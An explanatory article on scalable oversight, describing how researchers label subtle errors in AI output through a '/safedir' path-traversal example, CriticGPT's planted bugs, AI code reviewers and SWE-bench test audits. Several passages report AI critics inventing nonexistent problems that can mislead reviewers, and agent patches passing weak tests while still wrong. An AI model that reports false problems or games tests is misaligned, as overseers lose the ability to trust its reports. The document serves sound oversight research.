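# How researchers establish that an AI output contains an error ordinary reviewers miss

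## What it takes to know that an unnoticed error is there

AI systems write program code, mathematical proofs and answers to medical questions. People check much of this output before anyone relies on it, but they miss some errors. Scalable oversight is the research field concerned with helping people judge AI output that they find hard to check. Its researchers need to measure how many errors reviewers miss and whether an aid, such as a second AI model, lowers that number. To do this, they must already know which outputs in a set contain errors. But a competent person may have read an output and seen nothing wrong, so a researcher who says it contains an error needs better evidence than another reading of the same kind.

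The ground truth is whether an output actually contains an error, regardless of whether a reviewer notices it or what anyone says about it. Researchers score reviewers against a reference label, a recorded verdict of "error" or "no error" that they treat as the ground truth. Somebody assigned that label by some procedure, and it can be wrong. If a reviewer reports a real flaw in an output labeled "no error", the researchers count a correct report as a mistake.

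Subtle errors cause most of the trouble. A subtle error is a real error that most ordinary reviewers miss under their usual conditions. An ordinary reviewer is the kind of person a company would normally pay or expect to check the output, rather than a specialist in its exact subject.

### A function that reads as correct

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 programmers, most of them students, a set of short security-related tasks. One asked for a Python function that takes a file path and opens the file, but allows no access to files outside the directory "/safedir". GPT-4 later produced an answer to the same task, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used to show an AI model finding a bug. In shortened form the answer looks like this:

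```python
def get_file(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError
    return open(full)
```

`abspath` turns any path into a full one and resolves any "..", which means "go up one directory". If an attacker tries "/safedir/../etc/passwd", the path becomes "/etc/passwd" and the check rejects it. A file such as "/safedir/notes.txt" opens as it should. The condition is also worded almost like the task.

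`startswith` compares characters, not directories. The path "/safedir-old/x" begins with the same eight characters as "/safedir", so the function opens a file in a neighbouring directory. The function is also flawed because `abspath` does not follow symbolic links, which are file-system entries that point to another location, so a link placed inside "/safedir" can lead to a file outside it.

Researchers can't use a programmer's confidence to tell whether code contains an error. Perry and colleagues found that, among participants who had an AI assistant, those who gave insecure answers to this task trusted the AI to write secure code more than those who gave secure answers (an average of 4.0 versus 1.5 on the survey's scale). Researchers also need a clear requirement to establish ground truth. The "/safedir" task has one, but Perry and colleagues dropped another task from the analysis because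 its wording was too vague.

### Six kinds of evidence for the same bug

The simplest way to know that code contains a bug is to plant one. Suppose someone takes a version of the function that checks for "/safedir/", where the final slash keeps neighbouring directories out. They delete the slash and record the consequence. This is a planted error, whereas GPT-4's was a natural error, one that a model makes unprompted. The person who planted the bug knows where it is and what it does without having to find it. But their notes cover only that edit. The symbolic-link flaw was already in the code, so a reviewer who reports it is right even if the notes don't mention it.

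An executable check runs the code and compares its behaviour with the requirement. Here the tester creates a directory "/safedir-old" with a file x in it, calls the function on that path and gets the file back. Given the requirement, this proves that the function is faulty. Passing a test suite is much weaker evidence that the code is correct, because the faulty function would pass a suite that tried only a file inside the directory, "/etc/passwd", and a path with ".." in it.

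Even a test aimed at the bug can miss it. In *Docs*, a bug report to the cloud-software project OpenStack, Kaiser pointed out that the project's sample code for preventing this kind of attack compared strings in the same way. With "/home/ad" as the permitted directory, the code accepted "../admin/.ssh/id_rsa", a path to a key file in the neighbouring directory "/home/admin". Another contributor copied the code, ran it and got False, which suggested that the code was working correctly. But the path was relative, and Python resolves a relative path from the directory the program runs in. When Kaiser ran the same file from a directory under "/home", it printed True.

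A proof covers all inputs at once. The property to prove here is that the full path of every file the function opens consists of "/safedir", a slash, and something more. Any path that passes the check starts with "/safedir". If the path ends there, it names a directory, and Python will not open it as a file. If the next character is a slash, the property holds. If the next character is anything else, as in "/safedir-old/x", nothing in the code stops the function from opening the file. The proof fails at this case, which provides a counterexample. Adding the final slash to the check removes this case and allows the proof to be completed.

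A program can check each step of a formal proof written in a language such as Lean. This catches errors in the reasoning but not a badly chosen property. The property above concerns only the text of the path, so a function proven to satisfy it could still follow a symbolic link out of the directory.

A security specialist may well recognise the pattern on sight. GitHub's *Partial path traversal vulnerability*, a rule in the documentation for its code scanner CodeQL, describes the same mistake in Java. If the directory name does not end in a slash, a prefix check can also accept paths in sibling directories. According to the rule, the Java function programmers commonly use to clean up a path returns it without the final slash. Python's `abspath` removes the slash too. GPT-4's full answer passed the name of the safe directory through `abspath` before comparing, so typing "/safedir/" at the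 top would not have fixed the mistake.

Specialists also miss this bug. In May 2026, GitHub's *Uncontrolled data used in path expression*, a page on Python in the same documentation, marked the third of its three example functions "GOOD". That function checks whether a path starts with "/server/static/images", with no final slash, and GitHub comments that "regardless of the user input, the resulting path is safe". But the input "../images-old/x" leads to "/server/static/images-old/x", which passes the check. A study that took its reference labels from this page would label code with the "/safedir" bug as correct.

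OpenStack's fix, *More accurately match paths in safe path example*, applied Kaiser's point that the code should compare the components of a path, not substrings, but left some `startswith` calls in place. Stanley (2021) removed them in *Correct is_safe_path example in guidelines* on 2 July 2021, almost two years after Kaiser explained why the test gave two answers.

An AI critic is a model that points out possible errors for someone else to assess. In McAleese and colleagues' example, the critic commented that symbolic links and similarly named directories could get around the `startswith` line, and it recommended `os.path.commonpath`, which compares paths component by component. The comment is correct, but a reader can't tell that from the comment alone. The same critique also objected that the function opens files only for reading, which the task allows, and McAleese and colleagues note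 that the critic overstated the other issues it raised. Someone therefore has to confirm the comment, for instance by running the function on "/safedir-old/x".

The suggested remedy needs checking too. Applied to the output of `abspath`, `commonpath` blocks access to the neighbouring directory but not access through symbolic links. The corrected function in OpenStack's *Restrict path access to prevent path traversal* resolves the links first by default. A reviewer must also check the function's name, because Python has a similarly named function, `commonprefix`, that works one character at a time. The web framework Starlette used `commonprefix` and exposed files it should have kept private, according to OSV's *GHSA-v5gw-mw7f-84px*, an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities.

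The last kind of evidence is a failure in software that people already use. OSV's *GHSA-5789-5fc7-67v3* (5 May 2026) reports a flaw in Jupyter Server, which lets people run Python notebooks through a web browser. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5422* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, traces the flaw to a `startswith` check against the root directory's path with no final separator. On a shared server with folders called user1, user2 and so on, the person with folder user1 could read and change the files in user10 to user19.

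Evidence of this sort is hard to dispute, but it comes late. OSV lists every release up to 2.17.0 as vulnerable. Such evidence also depends on circumstances. On a server whose folder names do not overlap, which is the workaround OSV suggests, the bug would never show, and years of trouble-free use would prove very little. Here too, the proof came from a test. OSV describes no attack, only a short demonstration with two folders named "test" and "testtest".

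### Counting what a reviewer finds

Once researchers have the labels, they can score reviewers against them. For example, a reviewer might read all 1,000 functions in a hypothetical set, 200 of which contain the "/safedir" flaw.

| | Flaw present | Flaw absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reports the flaw | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Reviewer does not report it | 160 | 720 | 880 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

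Prevalence is the share of outputs that contain the error, here 200 of 1,000, or 20%. The detection rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of those errors that the reviewer finds, 40 of 200, or 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of outputs without the error that the reviewer reports as having it, 80 of 800, or 10%. Precision is the share of reported errors that are real, 40 of 120, or 33%.

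Precision depends on how common the flaw is as well as on the reviewer. If the detection rate stays at 20% and the false alarm rate at 10%, but half of the 1,000 functions contain the flaw, the reviewer makes 100 correct reports and 50 wrong ones, and precision rises to 67%. If only 20 functions contain it, the same reviewer makes 4 correct reports and 98 wrong ones, and precision falls to about 4%. A study that plants errors in much of its test set can therefore report a precision that nobody would reach on everyday output.

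It also matters what counts as finding the error. A reviewer might reject the "/safedir" function because it opens files only for reading, which is not the actual fault. If reviewers only have to give a verdict of "good" or "bad", that rejection is still counted as finding the error.

### Why agreement does not settle the label

The two column headings in the table, "flaw present" and "flaw absent", stand for the ground truth, and a study can fill in those columns only from its reference labels. When people make the labels, researchers usually report how well those people agree. In the study by Perry and colleagues, two of the authors went through all the answers and listed the mistakes, then used the list to define "secure", "partially secure" and "insecure". Two raters then classified each answer. Where the raters disagreed, three of the authors met and decided by majority. This is a form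 of adjudication, in which qualified judges examine disputed or suspected cases and settle on a final label.

For the security of the "/safedir" answers they report a Cohen's kappa of 0.875. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. If p_o is the share of items on which they agree, and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each of them uses each verdict, then

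κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In a made-up example with only two verdicts, two raters judge 100 functions. Both call 57 insecure and 37 secure, and they disagree on the other 6, with each rater calling three of those insecure. They agree on 94, so p_o is 0.94. Each rater says "insecure" 60 times and "secure" 40 times, so p_e is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Kappa is 0.42 / 0.48, or 0.875, the same value as in the real study.

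Kappa would be 0.875 whether none or all 37 of the functions that both raters approved contained the neighbouring-directory flaw, because the formula doesn't include the ground truth. Raters could have missed this flaw in the study by Perry and colleagues. The study's definitions for this task mention ".." and symbolic links, and its table of mistakes lists only those two. A function that resolved links properly but then compared the result with "/safedir", without the trailing slash, would make neither mistake and still have the flaw. Two raters working from the list could both mark it secure, and their agreement would count in favour of that label.

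Disagreement between raters is more informative than agreement. If two raters give the same function opposite verdicts, at least one of them is wrong, so a low kappa is good evidence that the individual ratings contain errors.

### Why a majority of reviewers does worse than one

Adding more reviewers and taking the majority verdict sounds like a remedy. For subtle errors it makes things worse. Let each of five reviewers notice the "/safedir" flaw with probability 0.2, independently of the rest. A majority notices it if three, four or five of them do:

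10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 ≈ 0.058.

If five reviewers each have an independent 20% chance of finding a flaw, a majority of them will find it only about 6% of the time. With 25 such reviewers, the figure drops to about 0.04%. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows that as a group of independent voters grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right if each voter is right more often than not, and almost certain to be wrong if each is wrong more often than not. The second case applies to subtle errors, which ordinary reviewers by definition usually miss.

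Another rule is to reject a function if any of the five reviewers objects to it. The chance that at least one notices a flaw is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. But if each reviewer also objects to 10% of sound functions, the panel would reject 41% of them. In the set of 1,000, it would reject about 134 faulty functions and 328 sound ones.

The assumption that reviewers err independently is also generous. Five programmers who all learned the check from the same faulty guideline would all approve the function, and no rule for counting their votes would reveal the flaw. AI models that serve as judges can share mistakes in a similar way. The panel can still supply a list of suspicions. For each one, somebody can run the function on the path the objector names and label the function by the result, regardless of the vote.

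## CriticGPT: bugs planted in code and an AI critic to find them

Running a function on a suspicious path shows whether it has a bug, but someone has to suspect that path first. A researcher who plants the bug can skip that step. In 2024, OpenAI used planted bugs to train an AI critic, CriticGPT, and to compare it with human reviewers.

OpenAI wanted a critic because the people whose judgments are used to train ChatGPT can miss its errors. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If they prefer an answer with a bug they didn't notice, the model learns to produce answers like it. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), ChatGPT's errors were becoming more subtle, which made them harder for these people to spot. CriticGPT, itself a version of GPT-4, reads a question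 and an answer and attaches comments to passages of the answer.

### How contractors planted a bug

A contractor took a programming question with ChatGPT's answer and edited the code to insert a subtle bug. The contractor then described the bug in a comment, as if they had come across it while reviewing the code. In an example that McAleese and colleagues print, the faulty code uses the expression `[[]] * n`. It looks like a way to make n empty lists. Python actually makes one empty list and n references to it, so a change to one of them appears in all of them:

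```python
rows = [[]] * 3
rows[0].append("a")
print(rows[2])    # prints ['a'], although nothing was added to rows[2]
```

The expression `[[] for _ in range(n)]` avoids the problem by making a new list for each row. The bug is easy to miss because the faulty version often works, such as when n is 1 and there is only one list, or when later code replaces whole rows instead of appending to them.

The contractors also tried to plant bugs that a critic would miss. They sampled three critiques of the edited code and checked that at least one missed the bug, although McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce this rule.

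The rule removes easy bugs, but it also affects the detection rate a study reports. If a critic catches a certain bug with probability p each time, it misses at least once in three tries with probability 1 − p³. A bug it catches 90% of the time survives the check in 27% of cases, and a bug it catches half the time survives in 88%. Suppose contractors write equal numbers of both kinds. The critic would catch 70% of all these bugs but only 59% of the ones that survive. Where contractors followed the rule, it lowered the detection rate of the critic, and of any critic with similar weaknesses, but didn't affect the human reviewers' rate unless people struggle with the same bugs. If a critic still beats people on such a set, the filter is probably not the reason.

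Planting bugs can also leave superficial traces in the code, which a critic could learn to recognise without understanding the bug. To check for this, McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to classify code as edited or unedited. The task was difficult for small models, which suggests that the edits left no easily detected traces.

### Why a known bug makes a critique easier to judge

Someone rating a critique of unfamiliar code faces the same difficulty as someone reviewing the code. They may not know whether a reported bug is real, and they can't tell what the critique has missed. A contractor who planted a bug knows one bug the critique should report. OpenAI had that contractor compare several critiques of the edited code and rate each from 1 to 7 on whether it pointed out the planted bug.

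Raters agreed more on this question than on whether a critique was complete, raised trivial complaints or invented a problem. They also agreed more often on which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a known bug. That mattered for training, because OpenAI used the ratings to build a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a critique, and then trained CriticGPT to score well on it. Critics trained only on unedited code did much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect that raters disagreed too much about such code to produce a good reward model.

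But the known bug helps raters with only one of these ratings. They must still use their own judgment to decide whether the critique's other comments are true. If ChatGPT's original code had a second bug, like the symbolic-link flaw in the "/safedir" function, a rater could mark a critic that reports it as having invented a problem. The labels behind the study's detection rates for planted bugs are therefore much more reliable than those behind its rates of invented bugs.

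### Inserted bugs and detected bugs

McAleese and colleagues tested critics on two sets of code, one with the inserted bugs and one with natural errors, which they call "detected bugs". Contractors had already caught these natural errors and described them well while rating ChatGPT's answers in the ordinary way.

The detected bugs were less severe and easier to catch than the inserted ones. Contractors also plant different mistakes from the ones a model makes, and CriticGPT adapted to their choices, learning to leave out many types of error that they rarely planted. Compared with ChatGPT as a critic, it did better on inserted bugs than on detected ones. On detected bugs, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone could even be less thorough than ChatGPT.

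The detected bugs avoid this problem, but they include only errors that a person had noticed. A natural error that every contractor missed is in neither the detected set nor the inserted set, because nobody noticed it or planted it. Reviewers most need help with these subtle natural errors.

### What the people and the critics found

The human reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience who spent about 50 minutes on each task, so they count as ordinary reviewers. The models caught more of the planted bugs than they did. McAleese and colleagues offer three explanations, in order of importance: the reviewers wrote shorter reviews, they sometimes didn't know the software library, and some of the bugs were hard to find.

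The first explanation weakens the comparison a little, because a reviewer who lists two problems has fewer chances of hitting the planted one than a critic that lists five. Working conditions matter too. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment with faults planted in four Python files, gave participants at most ten minutes per file. A detection rate from one of these studies is therefore weak evidence about reviewers in the other.

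For the detected bugs, McAleese and colleagues report how often raters preferred one source of critiques to another.

| Comparison on detected bugs | Preferred | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT over a human reviewer | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Human with CriticGPT over a human alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

The intervals extend about one standard error either way, so the usual 95% intervals would be nearly twice as wide. All three results would still be above 50%. However, they are preferences, and a rater may prefer a critique because it is clearer or more concise, so the 63% is not the share of errors that CriticGPT found.

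People who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than people who worked alone, but not more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did by itself, though more than unaided people. Their main contribution was therefore to filter out problems that CriticGPT had invented. Raters preferred the teams' critiques and CriticGPT's own critiques to those of unaided people about equally often.

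McAleese and colleagues also ran one experiment on natural errors that were identified by tests rather than by a reader. They sampled many ChatGPT solutions to hard programming-competition problems and paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution without running the code. The critiques did not significantly improve their accuracy. The critic was an early version, and McAleese and colleagues suspect it had far too little computing power relative to the amount used to find the solutions. The experiment is still the study's closest test of whether a critic helps people catch subtle natural errors, as measured against an independent label.

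### Finding more and inventing more

A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include the real one, but also trivial or false ones. McAleese and colleagues found that models that reported nonexistent bugs more often were also more likely to catch real ones.

They built a search procedure to control this balance. It makes the critic begin by quoting a passage of the answer, samples four ways to continue, keeps the two with the best reward-model scores, and continues from those. After four rounds it has 28 critiques and selects the one with the highest value of

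reward score + λ × number of quoted passages.

Suppose one critique quotes two passages and has a reward score of 1.0, while another quotes five and scores 0.4. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, and the procedure selects the short critique. If λ is 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, and it selects the long one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust λ without retraining the critic, but they did not know which setting would produce the best training data. They also say the rate of trivial and invented problems is still quite high.

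The best setting depends on what a false report costs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's later code reviewer and give the value of a comment as

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm.

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour of later work, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The comment is then worth making if it has more than a 29% chance of being right. If a correct comment would save only five minutes, it isn't worth making even if it is certain to be right. Trębacz and colleagues accepted a somewhat lower detection rate in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many.

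For a researcher who needs reference labels, a missed error does more harm than a false suspicion. A false suspicion takes some time to refute, but a missed error stays in the data as "no error" and distorts later measurements. Such a researcher should want a longer list of suspicions, provided that someone can check each one properly.

### The answers that reviewers had called flawless

The best-known result from the CriticGPT study comes from ChatGPT's training data, not from either set of bugs. McAleese and colleagues took a large number of answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not programming answers. They sampled one critique of each answer and, where the critique reported a problem, showed both to a reviewer. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer indicated that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate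 exercise without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

McAleese and colleagues conclude that the critic identified hundreds of errors in data that people had judged perfect. Many of these may well be errors. But the two percentages come from groups that differ in two ways, because the critic selected the answers in the 24% group and the reviewers in that group had also read its criticism.

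| "Flawless" answers | Reviewer sees no critique | Reviewer sees the critique |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 6% | |
| Only those in which the critic reported a problem | not measured | 24% |

Researchers could measure how much of the 18-point difference comes from the critic's choice of answers by giving the flagged answers to reviewers who don't know that a critic flagged them. If those reviewers downgraded 14% of the answers, for example, then 8 points would come from the critic's choice and 10 from reviewers reading the critique.

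Those 10 points would still be ambiguous, because a critique can help reviewers notice a real error they would have missed or convince them of one that isn't there. To estimate the second effect, researchers could mix in false critiques of answers they have good reason to believe are correct, and count how often reviewers accept them. Suppose reviewers downgraded 6% of the correct answers because of a false critique, and half of the critic's own reports were false. False critiques would then account for about 3 of the 10 points. The planted critiques would have to be as convincing as the critic's real mistakes, so the best source would be comments from a critic that somebody later disproved.

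OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing problems that a model has invented, but the 24% figure doesn't measure how often such persuasion happens. The 6% figure includes cases in which the second contractor was wrong or merely stricter than the first, so it doesn't measure error precisely either.

### How a critique changes the person who reads it

An earlier OpenAI study did address persuasion. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to criticise short summaries of a text, with or without eight critiques written by a model. Some summaries contained a flaw planted by their writer, who later checked which critiques mentioned it. Readers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. With help, their average rating of model-written summaries also fell from 5.6 to 4.9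 on a seven-point scale.

To see whether readers were accepting bad critiques, Saunders and colleagues had the people who wrote the misleading summaries judge every critique. They considered 71% valid when readers had help from the model and 73% when readers had none, so the model's suggestions barely changed the share of bad critiques. But the number of bad critiques rose, because assisted readers produced more critiques overall. Assisted readers averaged 0.96 valid critiques per summary and unassisted readers 0.62, which together with the percentages implies about 0.39 invalid critiques per summary with help and 0.23 without. If a single accepted critique is enough to label a summary as faulty, more sound summaries could be mislabeled even though the critiques are about as accurate on average. The writers were also reliable judges only of the flaws they had planted, and their verdicts on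 other critiques carried no more authority than another reader's opinion.

A critique can also stop people from looking elsewhere. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in 12 small programs. Most of the problems made the code harder to maintain, and the rest made it behave incorrectly. Twenty-nine developers carried out 72 reviews, working alone in some and starting from a review written by ChatGPT in others.

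ChatGPT's reviews mentioned 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from these reviews reported a median of 50%, the same as developers who started without one. Those given a review kept an average of 89% of ChatGPT's points, concentrated on the lines it had commented on, and added hardly any of the planted problems it had missed. One problem it missed was a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16, which is obvious once seen. Tufano and colleagues therefore recommend using the automated review only after a person has inspected the code.

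In a third condition, the researchers wrote a review covering every planted problem and gave it to developers, who believed it was automated. The developers usually kept all of it. This doesn't show whether they checked the comments carefully or trusted them blindly, because every comment was true and a developer who accepted the review unread would have scored just as well, so an experiment on persuasion would need to include some false comments.

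### AI code review since CriticGPT

AI critics have since come into everyday use. Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for practical use. Its successor can search a whole code repository and run the code, so it can test some suspected errors. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) a day from outside OpenAI. *Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025) describes a critic inside Google's coding agent Jules that reviews every change before the user sees it.

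These tools deal with natural errors, and their makers report how developers respond to the tools' comments. Inside OpenAI, developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 53% for changes written by people and 46% for changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But a code change is weak evidence that the comment identified a real error. A developer may follow a mistaken suggestion because it does no harm, or ignore a correct one because the bug doesn't matter. The lower rate for AI-written code might mean that the comments were worse or that developers cared less about the code.

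Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports a much more flattering figure for a similar product, with the company's engineers marking less than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. The tool found issues in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 issues. InfoQ (2026) adds that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted it. However, the 1% figure leaves out false findings that engineers ignored without marking, so the true share of wrong findings could be well above 1%. Neither company's figure measures the share of errors that the tool missed.

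OpenAI also measured correctness more directly, by having experienced software engineers rate review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) reported that comments from the newly released GPT-5-Codex were less likely to be incorrect or unimportant. These ratings don't cover problems the model missed. In a separate test of detection, Trębacz and colleagues used issues that an earlier reviewer had raised and people had confirmed. They point out that such a set can't be used to tell whether a new finding is correct. The detected bugs of 2024 had the same limitation.

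Test suites can expose natural errors that no reader has reported. Cihan (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, asked two models whether 492 pieces of AI-written code were correct. GPT-4o was right 68.5% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.9%. *ExecuCritic* (2026) also uses tests for training, rewarding a critic according to what happens when the code runs. This method avoids the artificial mix of planted bugs but needs a test for every training problem. Its largest relative gain was a 34% reduction in errors with imports and programming interfaces. Many of these errors stop a program as soon as it reaches them, so they are seldom subtle.

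Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, comes closer to a set of errors that reviewers miss. He had Claude Haiku 4.5 write Python functions and kept 110 that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, along with 150 that passed both. An auditing model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then read each function without seeing the hidden tests. In one reading, it caught 10.7% of the faulty functions. When it read each function eight times and any single objection counted as a rejection, it caught 30.0% (95% interval 20.0 to 40.7) but also rejected 16.0% of the correct functions. If a fifth of all functions were faulty, about a third of these rejections would be right.

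The trade-off that McAleese and colleagues described appears here too. One extra sentence in the instructions, telling the auditor to look for what the visible tests do not cover, raised its detection rate by 30.9 percentage points and its false alarm rate by 20.7. Pooling 20 readings from three families of models flagged 48.2% of the faulty functions, but also 36.0% of the correct ones. A better model can detect more faults without such an increase in false alarms. In an exploratory comparison with four readings each, GPT-6 Astra's detection rate was 11.5 points higher than the standard auditor's, with almost the same false alarm rate.

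Dong's results come from different code and a harder set of errors than OpenAI's 2024 results, so they do not show whether critics have improved since then. They do show that a critic can be useful enough for daily work and still miss most of the natural errors in a difficult set. Critics in large deployments have surpassed CriticGPT as tools, but there is still little evidence on how well critics find subtle natural errors.

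Even Dong's labels are not fully reliable. In two companion studies, on scientific results and data, he made both the faulty and the clean items himself. He later found that some of the auditor's objections to the clean items pointed to real defects he had introduced by accident. In the code study, the first three families of models missed 57 of the 110 faulty functions on every reading. Two AI raters, one of which had also run the experiments, agreed that for 44 of these the task description did not make clear which result the hidden tests required. If they are right, the auditor had no way to know that those functions were wrong, and it is doubtful that they should be labeled wrong at all.

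## SWE-bench: test suites as the judge of code, and the audits of the tests

Some of the hidden tests in Dong's study may have required results that the task descriptions never specified. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for AI coding agents, has the same problem on a larger scale. It labels an agent's code as passing or failing by running tests on it, so no reader has to notice an error. Flawed tests can make that label wrong, and several groups have audited the tests since 2024.

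### How the tests decide

Each SWE-bench task comes from an issue, usually a bug report or a request, filed with one of 12 open-source Python projects. The project's developers resolved the issue with a pull request that changed the code and added or altered tests. The agent receives the issue text and the code from before the pull request, but not the new or altered tests, and writes its own code change, called a patch.

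OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains the two groups of tests that then run on the patched code:

| Tests | On the old code | With the developers' fix | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL_TO_PASS | Fail | Pass | Check that the patch resolves the issue |
| PASS_TO_PASS | Pass | Pass | Check that the patch breaks nothing else |

A patch resolves the task only if it passes every test in both groups.

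This procedure guarantees that the tests can tell the old code from the developers' fix, known as the reference fix. An agent's patch is different code, and the tests can reject one that does what the issue asks, which adds a nonexistent error to the data, or accept one that doesn't, which is then recorded as correct.

### Tests that reject correct code

The Python checker pylint comes with a tool, pyreverse, that draws diagrams of a program's classes. In the task pylint-4551, a user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints. For a method that begins `def __init__(self, a: str = None)`, the user would like the diagram to show `a : String`. The developers' fix included a new helper function, `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it:

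```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue never mentions that name. An agent could put the same logic in a function called `read_hint`, or in no separate function, and produce exactly the diagram the user wanted. Python would still stop at the test file's import line, before running any of its tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this as an example of a narrow test, which enforces an implementation detail that the task leaves open.

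The task sympy-18199 concerns `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)`, a function in the mathematics library SymPy. It finds the numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reports that the function misses the root x = 0 when a is 17², n is 5 and p is 17. Zero is a root in this case because 17² is divisible by 17. A patch that adds the missing zero does everything the task describes.

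However, the developers' pull request resolved three issues and its tests cover all of them, while the task description contains only one. The pull request also made the function work when p is a composite number, such as 15. OpenAI calls these wide tests and found that models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

The two cases differ in what "correct" means. A pylint patch with a different function name has no fault a user could notice. The SymPy patch does what the agent was told to do, but less than the developers wanted.

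### Tests that accept wrong code

In django-10973, the agent has to change how the web framework Django passes a database password to a command-line program. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, print a patch that passes the tests. In shortened form it looks like this:

```python
env = os.environ.copy()
if passwd:
    env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd      # the reference fix has str(passwd)
subprocess.run(args, env=env)
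```

`subprocess.run` needs the password as text, so a password stored as the number 12345 causes an error. The original test uses only the password "secret". Yu and colleagues found 25 patches that passed without converting the password to text.

Whether those patches are wrong depends on whether Django should accept a number as a password. Yu and colleagues' summary of the task doesn't mention this, and they take the requirement from the reference fix. A critic could call their stricter test too narrow, for much the same reason as the import in pylint-4551.

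*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a clearer case, sympy-22714. SymPy is supposed to reject points with imaginary coordinates. When a user switched off automatic evaluation, it also rejected the ordinary point (1, 2), because the check treated any unevaluated imaginary part as nonzero. The developers corrected the check, but an agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy accepted (1, 2), as the issue required, but also accepted (i, 1). None of the tests used an imaginary point in this mode.

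A single input such as (i, 1) proves that a patch is wrong and that its tests are too weak. It is harder to prove that a test is too strict. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) points out that a failing patch isn't enough to prove this, because the patch may be wrong. Somebody has to compare the patch with a task description written in ordinary English, so most of what researchers know about strict tests comes from engineers' judgment.

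### Three developers per task

For the 2024 audit, OpenAI hired 93 developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Each developer first passed a trial based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's own engineers had labeled carefully. Three developers then reviewed each task separately. They rated, from 0 to 3, how vague the description was and how likely the FAIL_TO_PASS tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings on each question and dropped the task if either was 2 or 3.

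One objection was therefore enough to remove a task. As with the panel of reviewers for the "/safedir" function, this rule catches more faults than a majority vote but also rejects some sound items. OpenAI could accept losing them because it had so many tasks to choose from.

The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for unfair tests and 38.3% for vague descriptions. OpenAI removed 68.3% in all, leaving about 539, and selected 500 of these as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set contained more easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which is what one would expect if OpenAI had removed tasks that no agent could pass.

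The developers did not rate whether tests were too weak, though they could mention it in a free-text field. The main questions were about vague descriptions and tests that reject valid solutions, so the audit was much less suited to finding weak tests like the one in sympy-22714.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, was confident that only 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, partly because project maintainers had merged the reference fixes. Merging is good evidence that those fixes work, but it provides little evidence about whether the tests accept other fixes.

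### The 138 tasks that o3 kept failing

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% and rising slowly. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
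|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

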